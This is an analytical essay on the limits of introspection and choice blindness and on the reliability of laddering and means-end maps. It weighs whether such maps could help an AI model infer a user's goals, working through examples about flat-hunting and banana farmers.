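Nisbett and Wilson list several limits of these experiments. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The influence they manipulated may have been one of several causes, so a student who named another cause could have been right. Some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position only because it sounded foolish.

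*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking experiment, argues that critics of introspection have been looking for the wrong thing, because introspection is about the process of deciding, not its psychological causes. A shopper could be right that she compared the stockings for sheerness and settled on one pair, yet have no idea that its position affected her. This seems a fair defence of introspection, but it is less reassuring for someone using a ladder to predict choices, because the unnoticed cause still affects the choice.

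Group averages can't show which individuals were wrong about themselves, which matters for an assistant with only one user. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

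People noticed 13% of these 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% even when Johansson and colleagues counted everything participants said afterwards. Explanations given after a swap seemed just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others to raters who didn't know which were which. Some explanations could only be about the wrong face, such as admiring a woman's dark hair after choosing a blonde. But at least some people were still reporting something about their real choice, because they mentioned features that only the original face had, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

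Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. A year later, in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), they noted that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet nobody was actively running a programme of experiments to continue it. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), they tested the effect with consumer goods, secretly switching jams and teas after people had chosen one and before they tasted or smelled it again. People detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

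Later experiments suggest the blindness is less complete. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a replication with 32 people in Singapore, participants objected at once to 17% of the swaps, much as in the original. But by the end, 75% of them had reported a swap, half of these only when the experimenters asked about problems in general. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants noticed 19% of swaps at once and 61% at some point.

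Among the 87 adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, the rate of noticing a switched choice was about 10% at once and a little over half in retrospect, whether or not the choice was relevant to them. But none of these choices had consequences that last for years, as choosing a flat does.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people notice swaps without reporting them. They recorded the pupils of 64 people, since pupils widen with surprise. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not people reported them. Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people detected swaps they didn't report. That may be a little strong, because in the first of their two experiments only eleven people had usable data for unreported swaps. Still, the result seriously challenges the idea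 that people are blind to their own choices.

Grassi and colleagues' explanation does little to support laddering, though. If they are right, many participants knew that the picture wasn't the one they had chosen but still explained why they had chosen it, perhaps out of politeness or because they assumed they had pressed the wrong key. People who will do that for an experimenter may also give a respectable value to an interviewer who keeps asking why. That would fit the discursive account without implying that people lack self-knowledge.

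The best evidence for trusting people's reports comes from research on renting a home. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson et al., 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in total. In the main task, each person made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people rated how much weight they had given each attribute. Morris and colleagues separately estimated the weights from the choices themselves and correlated the two sets for each person. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reported weights followed the same pattern as the estimated ones.

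| Choices | Average correlation | Leaving out people who used only one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, same set for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Homes, different set for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The people who made the choices were also more accurate about their weights than observers who saw every choice and were paid for accuracy. So people weren't only inferring their weights from their own behaviour, as an outsider would. They were much less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, such as whether they had used a shortcut.

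This conflicts with Nisbett and Wilson less than it first appears, because Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that were on the screen and obviously relevant, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right under those conditions. The result suggests that the flat-hunter can say fairly reliably how much being near the office matters compared with size or noise. But participants didn't have to explain why an attribute such as traffic mattered to them, which is the first step in building a ladder.

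### Doing without the map

One could argue from Nisbett and Wilson's finding about the Updike passage that an assistant needs no map. If people explain themselves with theories that everyone around them shares, anyone who knows those theories can predict the explanations without interviewing anyone. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing in which people explain why they moved house, changed jobs or sold the car. Most people could list four reasons for wanting a flat near the office in a couple of minutes, and a model could list forty, including some that a cut-off level would have removed from the map.

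The model still has to find out which reason applies, and it can ask the user. Companies pool people's answers because they can't talk to every shopper, but an assistant can talk directly to the person whose reasons matter. It could ask the flat-hunter what she would do with the time she saved. Her answer would probably show whether she wants the time for family or study better than any count of other tenants' reasons. In Morris and colleagues' study, observers who had seen a hundred of a person's choices still knew less about her weights than she did, which suggests that asking can be more informative than even extensive observation. On this view, laddering might still be useful as a way of talking to a user, but the hierarchical value map would be unnecessary.

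This argument is about assistants from the start, but it extends psychological findings too far, since the students who predicted the effect of the passage and the observers were all people. There are also several objections to it.

A list of possible reasons doesn't show how common each one is. Many people have written about why they want a short commute, but far fewer have written about why a Ugandan farmer prefers one supplier of banana plants to another. A model might list the farmers' reasons correctly but be badly wrong about how common each one is, and interviews with thirty farmers could correct that.

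Shared theories can also be wrong in the same way for everyone. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Latané and Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. The participants insisted that the other people had made no difference. Others, who had only heard the experiments described, predicted that bystanders would make no difference either. A model that had learned only from such explanations would have learned the mistake along with the theory. (Latané and Darley's results are in print too, of course, so a model may know better in this famous case.)

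Asking has the sceptic's problem too, because the user may compose her answer on the spot, as an interviewee would. The assistant could avoid this by asking about options instead of reasons. "Would you give up the second bedroom for a ten-minute walk to work?" is similar to the questions that Morris and colleagues found people answer accurately, and the answer may be all the assistant needs to choose a flat. Such a question helps less when the right solution isn't a flat near the office at all. Some users will also have reasons they would rather not discuss, such as a plan to leave a partner, and too many questions would annoy almost anyone. Experiments can test how well models choose what to ask and when.

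### Where the views part

Five questions divide the goal view, the sceptical view and the no-map view:

1. Do maps repeat? If a second team interviews similar tenants and draws a different map, it is hard to maintain that either team recorded stable goals.
2. Do links have a direction, and do they chain? Inferring an end from a means requires that the office serves family life and not the other way round, and that a path of several links holds for the same person. A network of associations would guarantee neither.
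3. Do maps predict behaviour? If declared reasons are only talk, tenants who say "family" and tenants who say "money" should end up renting much the same flats.
4. Do maps fit individuals? A company can make good use of a map that describes no single customer correctly, but an assistant acting for one user could do harm with it.
5. Do maps add anything to a language model? Even a repeatable map that predicts what people rent would be redundant if a model guessed just as well without it, or could find out with one question.

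## Whether repeated studies produce the same map

Suppose a second team interviews thirty tenants about flat-hunting, and its map has no path from "near the office" to "family". An assistant using this map would miss a reason that appears in the first team's map. Which map to believe depends on why they differ. The tenants may have felt differently that month, or the interviewers may have used a form instead of a conversation. The coders may have put similar answers under different labels, or the analyst may have chosen a different cut-off.

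The best evidence is on how the analyst's choices affect the map, because anyone with a set of ladders can reanalyse them. There is least evidence on whether people give the same reasons when asked again, which is the question that matters most to the goal view.

### The same person on another day

The obvious test is to ladder the same people twice, some weeks apart, and compare their answers. Published tests of this kind are hard to find, even though marketers have used laddering since the 1980s.

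The closest evidence comes from repertory grids, tables in which a person rates people or things on her own constructs. Smith (2000), in *The Reliability and Validity of Structural Measures Derived from Repertory Grids*, interviewed twenty primary school teachers three times, about six months apart, and reports "impressive" stability for most measures. But these measures describe the pattern of the ratings, such as how closely two constructs go together. They don't show whether a teacher would give the same reason each time for caring about a construct. At most, the result suggests that the bottom of a ladder is fairly stable.

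*Laddering technique and tool use in knowledge acquisition* did repeat laddering itself, though to elicit what people knew about the corrosion of metals. Repeated exposure to the technique had no effect on how much it produced, so practice alone may not make a second interview yield more. But two interviews can produce equally long ladders with different goals at the top.

When a person's answers change between interviews, the change may be real rather than an error. The three reasons Kilwinger and van Dam gave for a missing link (no motive, no knowledge, or a subject the person never considers) can all change over time. A reminder can bring a goal to mind, people learn what products do, and a conventional farmer who goes organic starts judging his options differently. Someone looking for a flat may mention money in one interview and family in the next because they had a baby in between.

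Two studies could produce the same map even if many people's reasons changed between them. Suppose ten tenants want to live near the office for their families and ten want to live there to save money, and three months later all twenty have switched reasons. The two maps would be identical, but an assistant that relied on each tenant's reason from the first interview would be wrong about all of them. An assistant with one user therefore needs evidence of how long that user's reason lasts, which comparing maps can't provide.

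A successful retest also wouldn't settle the argument with the sceptics. If people explain themselves with theories that everyone around them shares, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, they could give the same wrong explanation every time. A failed retest would be more informative. If most tenants gave new reasons after two weeks in which nothing relevant had happened, it would be hard to believe that the interviews had uncovered the goals behind their search.

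### Interviewers and forms

*A comparison of three laddering techniques* (Russell, Busson and colleagues, 2004) compared three ways of asking about how mothers choose breakfast for their children: soft laddering interviews with 49 people, a paper questionnaire with 46 and a computer questionnaire with 45.

| | Most | Middle | Fewest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladders, leaving out values | Computer | Paper | Interview |
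| Links between levels of abstraction | Interview | Computer | Paper |

People in all three groups mentioned similar attributes and consequences. The format mainly affected how many ladders they gave and how they connected the items in them. Russell and colleagues think this is because people have to recall their reasons in an interview but can recognise them in a questionnaire. Different people took part in each format, which could also explain some of the difference, but both contrasts were statistically significant at the 1% level.

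An assistant could probably use any of the three maps to list what mothers care about at breakfast. But to infer an end from a means, it would have to rely on the links between them, and the formats changed those links.

More links aren't obviously better, either. Russell and colleagues found the map from the interviews hard to interpret and questioned the use of soft laddering when the aim is a succinct understanding of a complex food choice. A company may well want that, but an assistant doesn't need to take in a map at a glance, so a dense one is less of a problem for it if the extra links are real. The mothers may have failed to put these links on a form, or they may have thought of them because an interviewer was waiting, and we can't tell which from the number of links.

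Computerising the interview can change its results even when the questions are much the same. In the last of three experiments, *Laddering technique and tool use in knowledge acquisition* compared "textual" and "graphical" versions of laddering with a computerised tool. The amount of knowledge gained varied, but participants as a group had no favourite. Researchers can also use ready-made tables, which *Two means to the same end* (2000) found gave a more consistent picture of travellers' values than correlations between importance ratings did.

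Individual interviewers could matter as much as the format. Kilwinger and van Dam used five interviewers, each with two days of training, for their 31 Ugandan farmers, or about six farmers per interviewer. With a cut-off of four people, one interviewer who nudged farmers towards a favourite answer could have put a link on the map alone. They didn't compare the interviewers' results, and with so few farmers each, it would be hard to separate an interviewer's influence from chance differences between the farmers.

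An assistant could mistake this kind of interviewer bias for agreement, because four farmers who independently gave the same reason produce the same number in the implication matrix as four who took a hint from the same interviewer. A record of who conducted each interview would expose the worst cases.

### Coders

Reynolds and Gutman say that the key to consistent coding is to check it across several coders. Kilwinger and van Dam had two researchers code the ladders independently and settle disagreements by going back to the interviews. But they don't report how often the two initially agreed, and the final codes don't show whether they had disagreed about 2% of the answers or 30%.

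A high agreement rate on individual answers can also overstate how well coders agree on links and ladders. Suppose two coders agree on 90% of individual answers, and their disagreements fall at random. They would agree on both ends of only 81% of links (0.9 × 0.9), and on every element of about 66% of four-element ladders. The ladder figure is the relevant one for an assistant that follows a path from an attribute to a value.

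Two coders who work from the same list of labels can agree almost perfectly even when another team would have written a different list. Differences between lists seem a more serious problem than disagreement between coders. In the flat example, splitting "more time at home" into time for family and time for work produced a different map, even though nobody had misread an answer. A fair test would give the raw interviews to two teams and let each write its own labels.

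Kilwinger and van Dam show how much the labels can matter. They drew one map with "improved cultivar" and "traditional cultivar" as separate attributes and another with both under "cultivar type". On the first map, farmers valued traditional bananas for their good taste and long lifespan, and improved ones for their big bunches. On the second, those links disappeared, but "cultivar type" now led to disease resistance and adaptability to the environment.

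The new links presumably appeared because some farmers credited traditional plants with disease resistance and others credited improved ones. Neither group was large enough to pass the cut-off alone, so their shared concern appeared only when the labels were combined.

Suppose a farmer asks an assistant for traditional banana plants. With the first map, the assistant could guess that he cares about taste. With the second, it could guess that he cares about disease, but it wouldn't know whether farmers like him think traditional plants are better or worse in that respect. Even if he mentioned disease himself, the assistant couldn't use the second map to decide which plants to suggest.

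Kilwinger and van Dam suggest that text-analysis software could code answers more systematically and store each one at several levels, from the farmer's original statement up to the broadest label, but they say researchers still need to test its accuracy against coding by hand. Language models are now an obvious candidate for this coding. Even without better coding, keeping the original words would help an assistant a great deal, because it could use the broad label to notice that disease matters to farmers and then look up what each farmer had said about it.

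### Counting and cut-offs

The banana study also shows how much two maps can differ even when they come from the same interviews and the same coding. The 31 farmers each named seven attributes on average and gave sixteen ladders, far more than the two or three that Reynolds and Gutman expect. After coding, Kilwinger and van Dam had 88 different elements and 420 different direct links between them.

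Of these links, 60% came from only one farmer each. Farmers mentioned 198 links (47%) only once, and each of another 54 came up more than once but always from the same farmer.

Kilwinger and van Dam then drew two maps. For one they counted every mention of a link and used a cut-off of 6, and for the other they counted the people who mentioned it and used a cut-off of 4. They chose the cut-offs to make the maps about the same size.

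| | Counting mentions, cut-off 6 | Counting people, cut-off 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Links drawn, out of 420 | 53 (13%) | 51 (12%) |
| Attributes shown, out of 40 | 10 (25%) | 15 (38%) |
| Consequences shown, out of 23 | 21 (91%) | 20 (87%) |
| Personal values shown, out of 25 | 15 (60%) | 6 (24%) |

The maps agree well on how many consequences to show but very poorly on values. A farmer who gives sixteen ladders can repeat the same link near the top many times. At least nine values appear on the first map only because three or fewer farmers repeated a link to them.

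An assistant that used the map of mentions could overestimate how common those nine values are. But the map of people would give it no sign that farmers had mentioned nineteen of the 25 values at all. Neither map is much good for inferring the value behind a request. Using the same cut-off for both doesn't help, because a cut-off of 6 leaves the map of people with only 24 links, and several of its chains start or stop at a consequence.

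Kilwinger and van Dam recommend counting people and using specific labels to study how people evaluate products, but counting mentions and using broader labels to study why people value them. An assistant that infers goals needs to know why people value products, so on this advice it should count mentions. However, mention counts would mislead a system that treats them as odds.

The cut-off itself makes a map fragile. A link needed at least four farmers to appear on the map of people. Of the 51 links that appeared, 18 came from exactly four farmers, so each would have been dropped if one of those farmers had left it out. Another 39 links came from exactly three farmers and missed the cut-off by one.

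Some of this is luck in who gets interviewed. Suppose one in six tenants would link "near the office" to "low travel cost", and two teams each interview thirty tenants at random with a cut-off of 5. Each team has a 58% chance of finding at least five such tenants, so the chance that one map shows the link and the other doesn't is about 49% (2 × 0.58 × 0.42), even if both teams make no mistakes. A link that half of all tenants would make is practically certain to appear on both maps.

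So repeated studies will probably agree on the common reasons and disagree on many of the rarer ones. Unfortunately, the common reasons are the ones an assistant could most easily have guessed. CGIAR recommends open interviews partly because farmers may raise motivations that researchers could not have imagined. Often only one or two people will mention such a motivation, and a cut-off of 4 would then remove it.

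#### The two-thirds rule

These results look much worse than Reynolds and Gutman's rule of thumb that a cut-off of 4 can keep as many as two-thirds of all relations. In the banana study, the same cut-off kept 26% of the links when counting mentions and 12% when counting people. Kilwinger and van Dam suggest that farmers, as experts investing in their own production, may give more attributes and longer ladders than ordinary shoppers. They also warn that studies differ too much in their methods, and report too little about them, for a firm comparison.

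Part of the gap may come from what the percentages measure. A link with twenty mentions and a link with one mention each count as one of the 420 links. If we count mentions instead, the banana map does much better:

- 198 links had one mention, 78 had two and 35 had three, so a cut-off of 4 discards 459 mentions.
- The other 109 links had at least 606 mentions between them.
- The map therefore keeps about 57% of all mentions or more, although it keeps only 26% of the different links.

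If Reynolds and Gutman meant the share of mentions, the banana study could be close to their two-thirds.

Counting each farmer once for each link he made gives a lower figure, with the cut-off keeping between 35% and 58% of the total. The upper limit assumes that all 31 farmers made all 18 of the most popular links, which is very unlikely. So the two-thirds rule fails here even at the upper limit, though not as badly as the 12% figure suggests.

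Software can use the whole implication matrix, so an assistant could avoid most of this by not using a cut-off. For each link, it could store the number of people, the number of mentions and the sample size. If four of thirty tenants in one study and six of thirty in another wanted to save on travel, the results would then look like two similar estimates, instead of a map with the link and a map without it. For each of the 252 links that only one farmer made, the count is almost no evidence of how common the reason is, but it does show that at least one person gave it. An assistant could ask about such a reason rather than act on it.

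### Better interviews

Keeping all the data doesn't help if the ladders are poor. Reynolds and Phillips proposed in 2009 that researchers judge an interview by the share of its ladders that are complete, with every level from attribute to value. Interviewers who give up too early would score low on this measure, but those who push too hard would score high. For example, the man who guessed that his friends served wine coolers because of their self-esteem gave a complete ladder, but it is one of the least convincing in Reynolds and Gutman's article.

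Others would shorten the interview because they think people give their most important reasons first and the later ladders are worse. This seems plausible, and a shorter interview would be easier to repeat. But by one definition, a ladder is good only if at least 5% of respondents gave it, so an unusual reason counts as bad no matter how much it matters to the person who has it.

*Conducting Consistent Laddering Interviews Using CLAD* (Korenini, 2012) makes the more ambitious proposal of checking people's answers during the interview. In consistent laddering, the person also rates a set of real options on each construct she mentions, and says how important each construct is to the one above it. A program called CLAD looks for inconsistent answers, and the interviewer asks about them.

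Suppose a flat-hunter says that a short commute gives her more time at home, and mentions no other influence on it. She then rates several flats from 1 to 5 for both commute and time at home. If only the commute affects her time at home, flats she rates highly for one should also rate highly for the other. But she gives the flat next door to the office 5 for commute and 2 for time at home. When the interviewer asks why, she explains that her manager would call her in at weekends. An ordinary ladder would have gone straight from the short commute to family life and left out the weekend work.

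Korenini calls the mismatch the error of anticipation. To calculate it, the program takes the rating it expected for each flat (*x*) and the rating she gave (*y*), and combines the differences:

distance = (|x₁ − y₁|³ + |x₂ − y₂|³ + …)^(1/3)

It then divides this distance by the largest one possible, which gives a score from 0 to 100. Cubing the differences makes large mismatches count for more. One flat that is three points off gives a distance of 3, while three flats that are each one point off give a distance of about 1.4. This is appropriate because people can't rate flats very precisely, so small mismatches probably mean little.

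When several constructs lead to the same one, the importance ratings affect the program's prediction. In Korenini's example, someone expects wealthy people to wear expensive clothes but says that one wealthy man wears cheap ones. Her answers are consistent if she also thinks that he is stingy and that stinginess matters more than wealth.

The same checks can reveal that the conversation has drifted. Someone discussing winter sports might go from the weight of the equipment to the weather up north, which still fits the topic but has little to do with the weight. The interviewer would notice the low importance rating and high error, then resume from the last sensible answer.

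Korenini also points out that asking only "why?" can miss important means. A person's idea of driving safely might be recorded only as checking the rear-view mirror, because her ladder started there. If the error is high, the interviewer can ask "in which way?" and work downwards to find what else she has in mind.

All this should reduce misunderstandings, and with them some of the differences between interviewers. But a person can give one consistent account today and a different, equally consistent one a month later, so the method still needs a retest. Korenini assumes that people are consistent but accepts that this may be false. If it is, someone who has to explain a mismatch may invent a reason that removes it. The manager who calls at weekends could be the flat-hunter's real concern, or she could have thought of him because she had to explain why her answer was a 2 when the program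 predicted a 5.

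## Whether links run one way and can be chained

Even if repeated studies agreed on every link, an assistant would still need a rule for getting from a request to a goal. The obvious rule treats each link as a probability:

P(end given means) = people who linked the means to the end ÷ people who mentioned the means

When a path has several links, the assistant multiplies their probabilities. Of the thirty invented flat-hunters, twenty wanted to be near the office, sixteen of them for a short commute. Ten of those sixteen wanted the short commute for more time at home. Counting the people who asked for a home office, twenty wanted more time at home, thirteen of them for achievement and seven for family. So for a user who asks for a flat near the office, the rule gives:

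- achievement: 16/20 × 10/16 × 13/20 = 32.5%
- family: 16/20 × 10/16 × 7/20 = 17.5%

The ladders show that this is wrong. Of the twenty people who wanted to be near the office, four had ladders that ended in achievement (20%) and six had ladders that ended in family (30%).

| Value | True share of the 20 | Multiplying, all links | Multiplying, cut-off of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 30% | 17.5% | 21.9% |
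| Health | 30% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Achievement | 20% | 32.5% | 40.6% |
| Financial security | 20% | 20% | 0% |

With all the links, the rule ranks family last when it is tied for first. An assistant that followed the rule would look for a quiet room with a desk when it should look for a nursery. With only the links that pass the cut-off, achievement looks twice as common as it is, because the rule divides the four people who wanted to save money among the other three goals.

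The error comes from the last step. Ten people wanted to be near the office to have more time at home, and six of them wanted the time for family. Of the ten who wanted a home office for the same reason, only one did. Pooling the two groups gives seven in twenty, or 35%, which is badly wrong for both. Multiplying is only safe if, once we know that someone wants more time at home, her original request tells us nothing more about why. Statisticians call this conditional independence:

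P(family given more time at home and near the office) = P(family given more time at home)

In the flat data, the left side is 60% and the right side is 35%.

For a bare request, the assistant can take the estimate directly from the implication matrix, without multiplying. The matrix records that six people out of twenty, or 30%, linked "near the office" to "family" indirectly. But it only counts pairs. If the user adds that she wants more time at home, the assistant needs to know how many people had all three elements on one ladder, so it has to keep the ladders themselves. Kilwinger and van Dam cite a similar standard for dominant chains, which should accurately represent many individual ladders. The path from a home office to family would fail that standard because only one person's ladder follows it.

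Keeping whole ladders makes the samples small very quickly. The 60% above comes from ten people. If independence held, the assistant could use all twenty people who wanted more time at home and get a steadier estimate, so it matters a lot whether independence holds for real products.

### Evidence on independence

The association pattern technique records links in two separate tables. A respondent ticks "more time at home" against "family" once, whichever attribute she has in mind. To join the tables into chains, a researcher has to assume that the links in one don't depend on the links in the other. Ter Hofstede and colleagues tested this assumption for four products when they developed the technique, and found support for it.

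They also compared the technique with laddering. The two methods produced different content, but they found no reason to reject the hypothesis that the methods shared a structure. The same rule might suit both kinds of data, but an assistant using it would presumably get different answers from each, because the input numbers differ.

I would put only moderate weight on the support for independence, because the tables can show that different people make different links, but not that one person's links depend on where she started. Suppose a tenant wants to live near the office to see her children and wants a home office to finish her degree. She would tick both "family" and "achievement" against "more time at home", and the tables would not show which value goes with which wish.

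A study can also appear to support independence because it was too small to detect the dependence. For example, if the twenty people who wanted more time at home were a real sample, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.06, and a researcher using the usual 5% threshold would keep the assumption of independence. The assistant would then keep ranking family and achievement in the wrong order. A larger survey would be much more likely to detect a difference of this size, but might still miss a small one.

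Independence might also hold within groups of similar people but fail when researchers pool the groups. *International market segmentation based on consumer-product relations* (Ter Hofstede, Steenkamp and Wedel, 1999) proposed a method that uses means-end chains to find market segments that cross national borders. Splitting the flat-hunters by what they asked for would remove the error completely. For those who wanted to be near the office, the calculation would be 16/20 × 10/16 × 6/10 = 30%. Here the request identifies the group. If the groups were parents and students, the assistant would have to find out which the user was, and by then it would already have most of the information it was meant to infer.

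### Asking about both directions

So far I have assumed that each link runs one way, from a means to its end. Van Rekom and Wierenga doubted this. They thought it significant that published studies contain pairs of goals that each lead to the other, even though laddering discourages such answers. In a 1996 recycling study, for example, saving the environment and avoiding landfills each led to the other. There are also longer loops. Pieters and colleagues' weight-loss study has one through self-esteem, confidence and achievement, and a study of shoppers has one through the right clothing, feeling good and reducing uncertainty.

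A loop on a pooled map doesn't necessarily reflect what any one respondent believes. If half the respondents say that confidence leads to achievement and the other half say the reverse, the map will show links both ways even though each respondent's hierarchy runs only one way. Finding out whether individuals hold such loops requires asking the same person about both directions, as van Rekom and Wierenga did.

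Their questionnaire about choosing an employer had eleven items, such as feeling fine, learning something and being motivated. These make 55 pairs, each with a possible link in either direction, so each student had 110 links to accept or reject. The students worked down the table one column at a time and therefore judged the two directions of each pair at different times. Of the thousand students who got the questionnaire, 136 completed this part.

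The students accepted a great many links, about 81 of the 110 on average, or 74%. Someone who accepted 74% of links at random would accept both directions for 55% of pairs (0.74 × 0.74), so simply counting the two-way pairs would prove very little. Van Rekom and Wierenga therefore estimated, for each student, how much accepting a link in one direction raised the odds of accepting it in the other:

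ρ = log (odds of accepting "B leads to A" if she accepted "A leads to B" ÷ odds if she did not)

The estimate allows for how many links the student accepted in total and how often each item served as a means or an end. A positive ρ means her links tended to run both ways, and a negative ρ means they tended to run one way. ρ averaged 1.20 across the 126 students for whom it could be estimated, which corresponds to odds about 3.3 times as high.

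Students varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 3.5, nearly three times the average itself. The estimate was positive for 70 students (56%), negative for 45 (36%) and exactly zero for eleven. Those with negative estimates leaned towards the one-way links that means-end theory expects.

To check whether two-way pairs were more common than chance would produce, van Rekom and Wierenga generated 10,000 random tables for each student, in which every item served as a means, and as an end, exactly as often as in the student's own answers. One student, for example, had ten two-way pairs, against an average of 8.84 in the random tables. Across the 121 students they could test this way, the excess was statistically significant (p = 0.001). Only ten students individually had significantly more two-way pairs than expected, and about six would by chance alone. Another fifteen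 could not be tested because they had accepted so many links that no other table fitted their totals. On average, these students gave two-way answers for 47 of the 55 pairs.

The second study was about motivation at a Dutch software house. After 25 laddering interviews, van Rekom and Wierenga took the 24 items in the upper half of the map, such as satisfying the client, being professional and making a profit. Asking about every pair would have taken 552 questions, so they put eight items in each of three versions of a questionnaire. They posted these to every fourth employee, and 146 of the 248 came back.

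| Group | Average ρ | Odds multiplied by about | p-value for excess two-way pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1.20 | 3.3 | 0.001 |
| Software house, version 1 | 1.56 | 4.8 | 0.015 |
| Software house, version 2 | 1.88 | 6.6 | 0.003 |
| Software house, version 3 | 2.30 | 10 | below 0.001 |

The tendency was stronger here than among the students, and it appeared in all three versions, which shared no items. Individuals again varied widely. I think this shows that people often accept links in both directions when a questionnaire lets them. The implications for a map of flat-hunting are less clear.

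### How much direction is left

Van Rekom and Wierenga report what share of students accepted each of the 110 links, and the shares look less symmetrical than their conclusion. For 40 of the 55 pairs, more than half the students accepted each direction. But for thirteen pairs, the two directions differed by at least thirty percentage points. Here are some of both kinds:

| A | B | "A leads to B" | "B leads to A" |
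|---|---|---|---|
| Being motivated | Performing properly | 96% | 94% |
| Not getting annoyed | Feeling fine | 89% | 88% |
| Growing into a higher position | Getting far in one's career | 94% | 54% |
| Performing properly | Getting far in one's career | 88% | 38% |
| Learning something | Satisfaction | 93% | 38% |

Nearly all the students thought that learning something leads to satisfaction, and most of them rejected the reverse, so an assistant could use this as a one-way link. It would lose this distinction if it treated every link as two-way. But if it trusted the arrows on a laddering map, it would miss that motivation and good performance lead to each other.

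The tests also remove some of the evidence of direction, because they hold constant how often each item serves as a means and as an end. This control is sensible, since students who accept everything would otherwise swamp the result. But on average, "learning something" was a means to 8.7 of the ten other items and an end for only about 5.7, which is the imbalance we would expect of an item lower in a hierarchy. The tests therefore show that two-way pairs are more common than each item's general role would predict, which is a weaker claim than that there is no hierarchy.

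The choice of items matters even more. The students' items were those that interviewees had most often named as ends, and the software house's came from the top half of the map. None of them is as concrete as a flat's location. Most tenants would agree that living near the office leads to a short commute, but I doubt many would agree with the reverse. Links at the bottom of a map may well run mostly one way, because the flat's features physically cause the consequences. (There are exceptions. Van Rekom and Wierenga mention that a furniture buyer may care about a brand's prestige because it ensures a nice colour of wood, which is a link from something abstract to an attribute.) If so, an assistant could trust the link from the office to the commute, but would have to be more careful with those between health, achievement and self-esteem.

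People can also accept that one thing leads to another without pursuing the first for the sake of the second. Someone can believe that sleeping well makes her calmer and that being calmer helps her sleep, yet want to be calm only so that she can sleep. Her reasons for acting then run one way even though she believes the causes run both ways. The questionnaire asked students which things lead to which, so a student with a strict hierarchy of goals could honestly have accepted most of the links.

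Van Rekom and Wierenga became more cautious between versions of their paper. The 2002 working paper concludes that means-end structures may be better thought of as networks than as straight hierarchies. *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data* (van Rekom and Wierenga, 2007), the journal article, still finds the links symmetrical "rather than asymmetrical", but concludes that they are "not necessarily hierarchical". It recommends using a network when links run both ways, and says that researchers who use laddering need to test the assumption of hierarchy. That seems about right to me, and an assistant's designer could test the assumption for flat-hunting with one extra questionnaire.

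### Whether higher means more important

The items at the top of a hierarchical map are not necessarily the most important ones. Van Rekom and Wierenga asked people to rate the importance of the students' eleven items from 1 to 7, and found essentially no correlation between an item's importance and its height on the map (−0.09). Importance correlated strongly (0.74) with centrality, the total number of links in which an item appears, whether as a means or as an end. "Get far in your career" was near the top of the map but had the lowest importance rating. "Be motivated" was the most central item, but this was not apparent from the map.

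The comparison slightly favors centrality, which came from the questionnaire, whereas height in the map came from interviews with twenty other students. The number of times those students named each item as an end is a fairer measure to compare with height, because both come from the same interviews. This count correlated 0.60 with importance, still a much stronger correlation than height's.

However, all of these figures are based on only ten or eleven items. With ten items, an observed correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.6. Leaving out "get far in your career" changes the observed correlation to about +0.2. Height may still be related to importance, but I wouldn't assume a strong relation without checking.

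Neimeyer and colleagues (2001), in *Snakes versus ladders*, laddered 103 university students about their personal constructs and compared the rungs of each ladder. Students rated the higher rungs as more important and harder to put into words, and took longer to express them. The lower rungs dealt more often with attitudes and interests, and the higher ones with purpose and meaning. Interviews that began with something more concrete took more rungs to reach these central themes, as we would expect if laddering moves step by step from concrete constructs to more central ones.

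The two results conflict less than they seem to. Neimeyer and colleagues compared the top and bottom of one person's ladder, whereas van Rekom and Wierenga compared items that were nearly all high up on a map pooled from many people. Importance could easily rise from the location of a flat to family life without rising further from family life to self-esteem. But Neimeyer and colleagues' findings concern height on the ladder and don't test whether the links run one way. A student who has just said that purpose is the reason for everything below it will probably rate purpose as important, whether or not she would also have accepted the links in reverse.

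Phillips and Reynolds (the Reynolds of Reynolds and Gutman) defend the hierarchy more directly in *A hard look at hard laddering* (2009). They reviewed hard and soft laddering studies that had reached conflicting conclusions about the hierarchy, then reanalysed the data and reclassified the content codes. They argue that the conflicts seem to come from studies that broke the basic assumptions of laddering.

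This kind of objection has some force against van Rekom and Wierenga's questionnaire, which didn't ask the students why anything mattered to them or get them to think of a particular choice. But reclassifying the codes can also hide evidence against a hierarchy. If an analyst decides that "feeling fine" is a value and "being motivated" is a consequence, then a student who says she wants to feel fine in order to be motivated appears to have made a mistake. With enough such corrections, any set of answers will look hierarchical. A better test would fix the codes first and then ask about links in both directions.

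Bell, Caputi and Miller (2016), in *Modeling hierarchical relationships in Hinkle's implications grid data*, reanalyzed the 28 grids that Hinkle had published in his 1965 thesis. Hinkle had noted that in a hierarchy, if A implies B and B implies C, then A must also imply C, but he didn't test whether his data met this requirement. Bell and colleagues fitted a model designed around it, then compared the original constructs with the "laddered" ones, which Hinkle had obtained by asking why. If the laddered constructs were higher in the hierarchy, implications should run mostly from the originals to them. But on average, there were as many implications from the laddered constructs to the originals as in the other direction.

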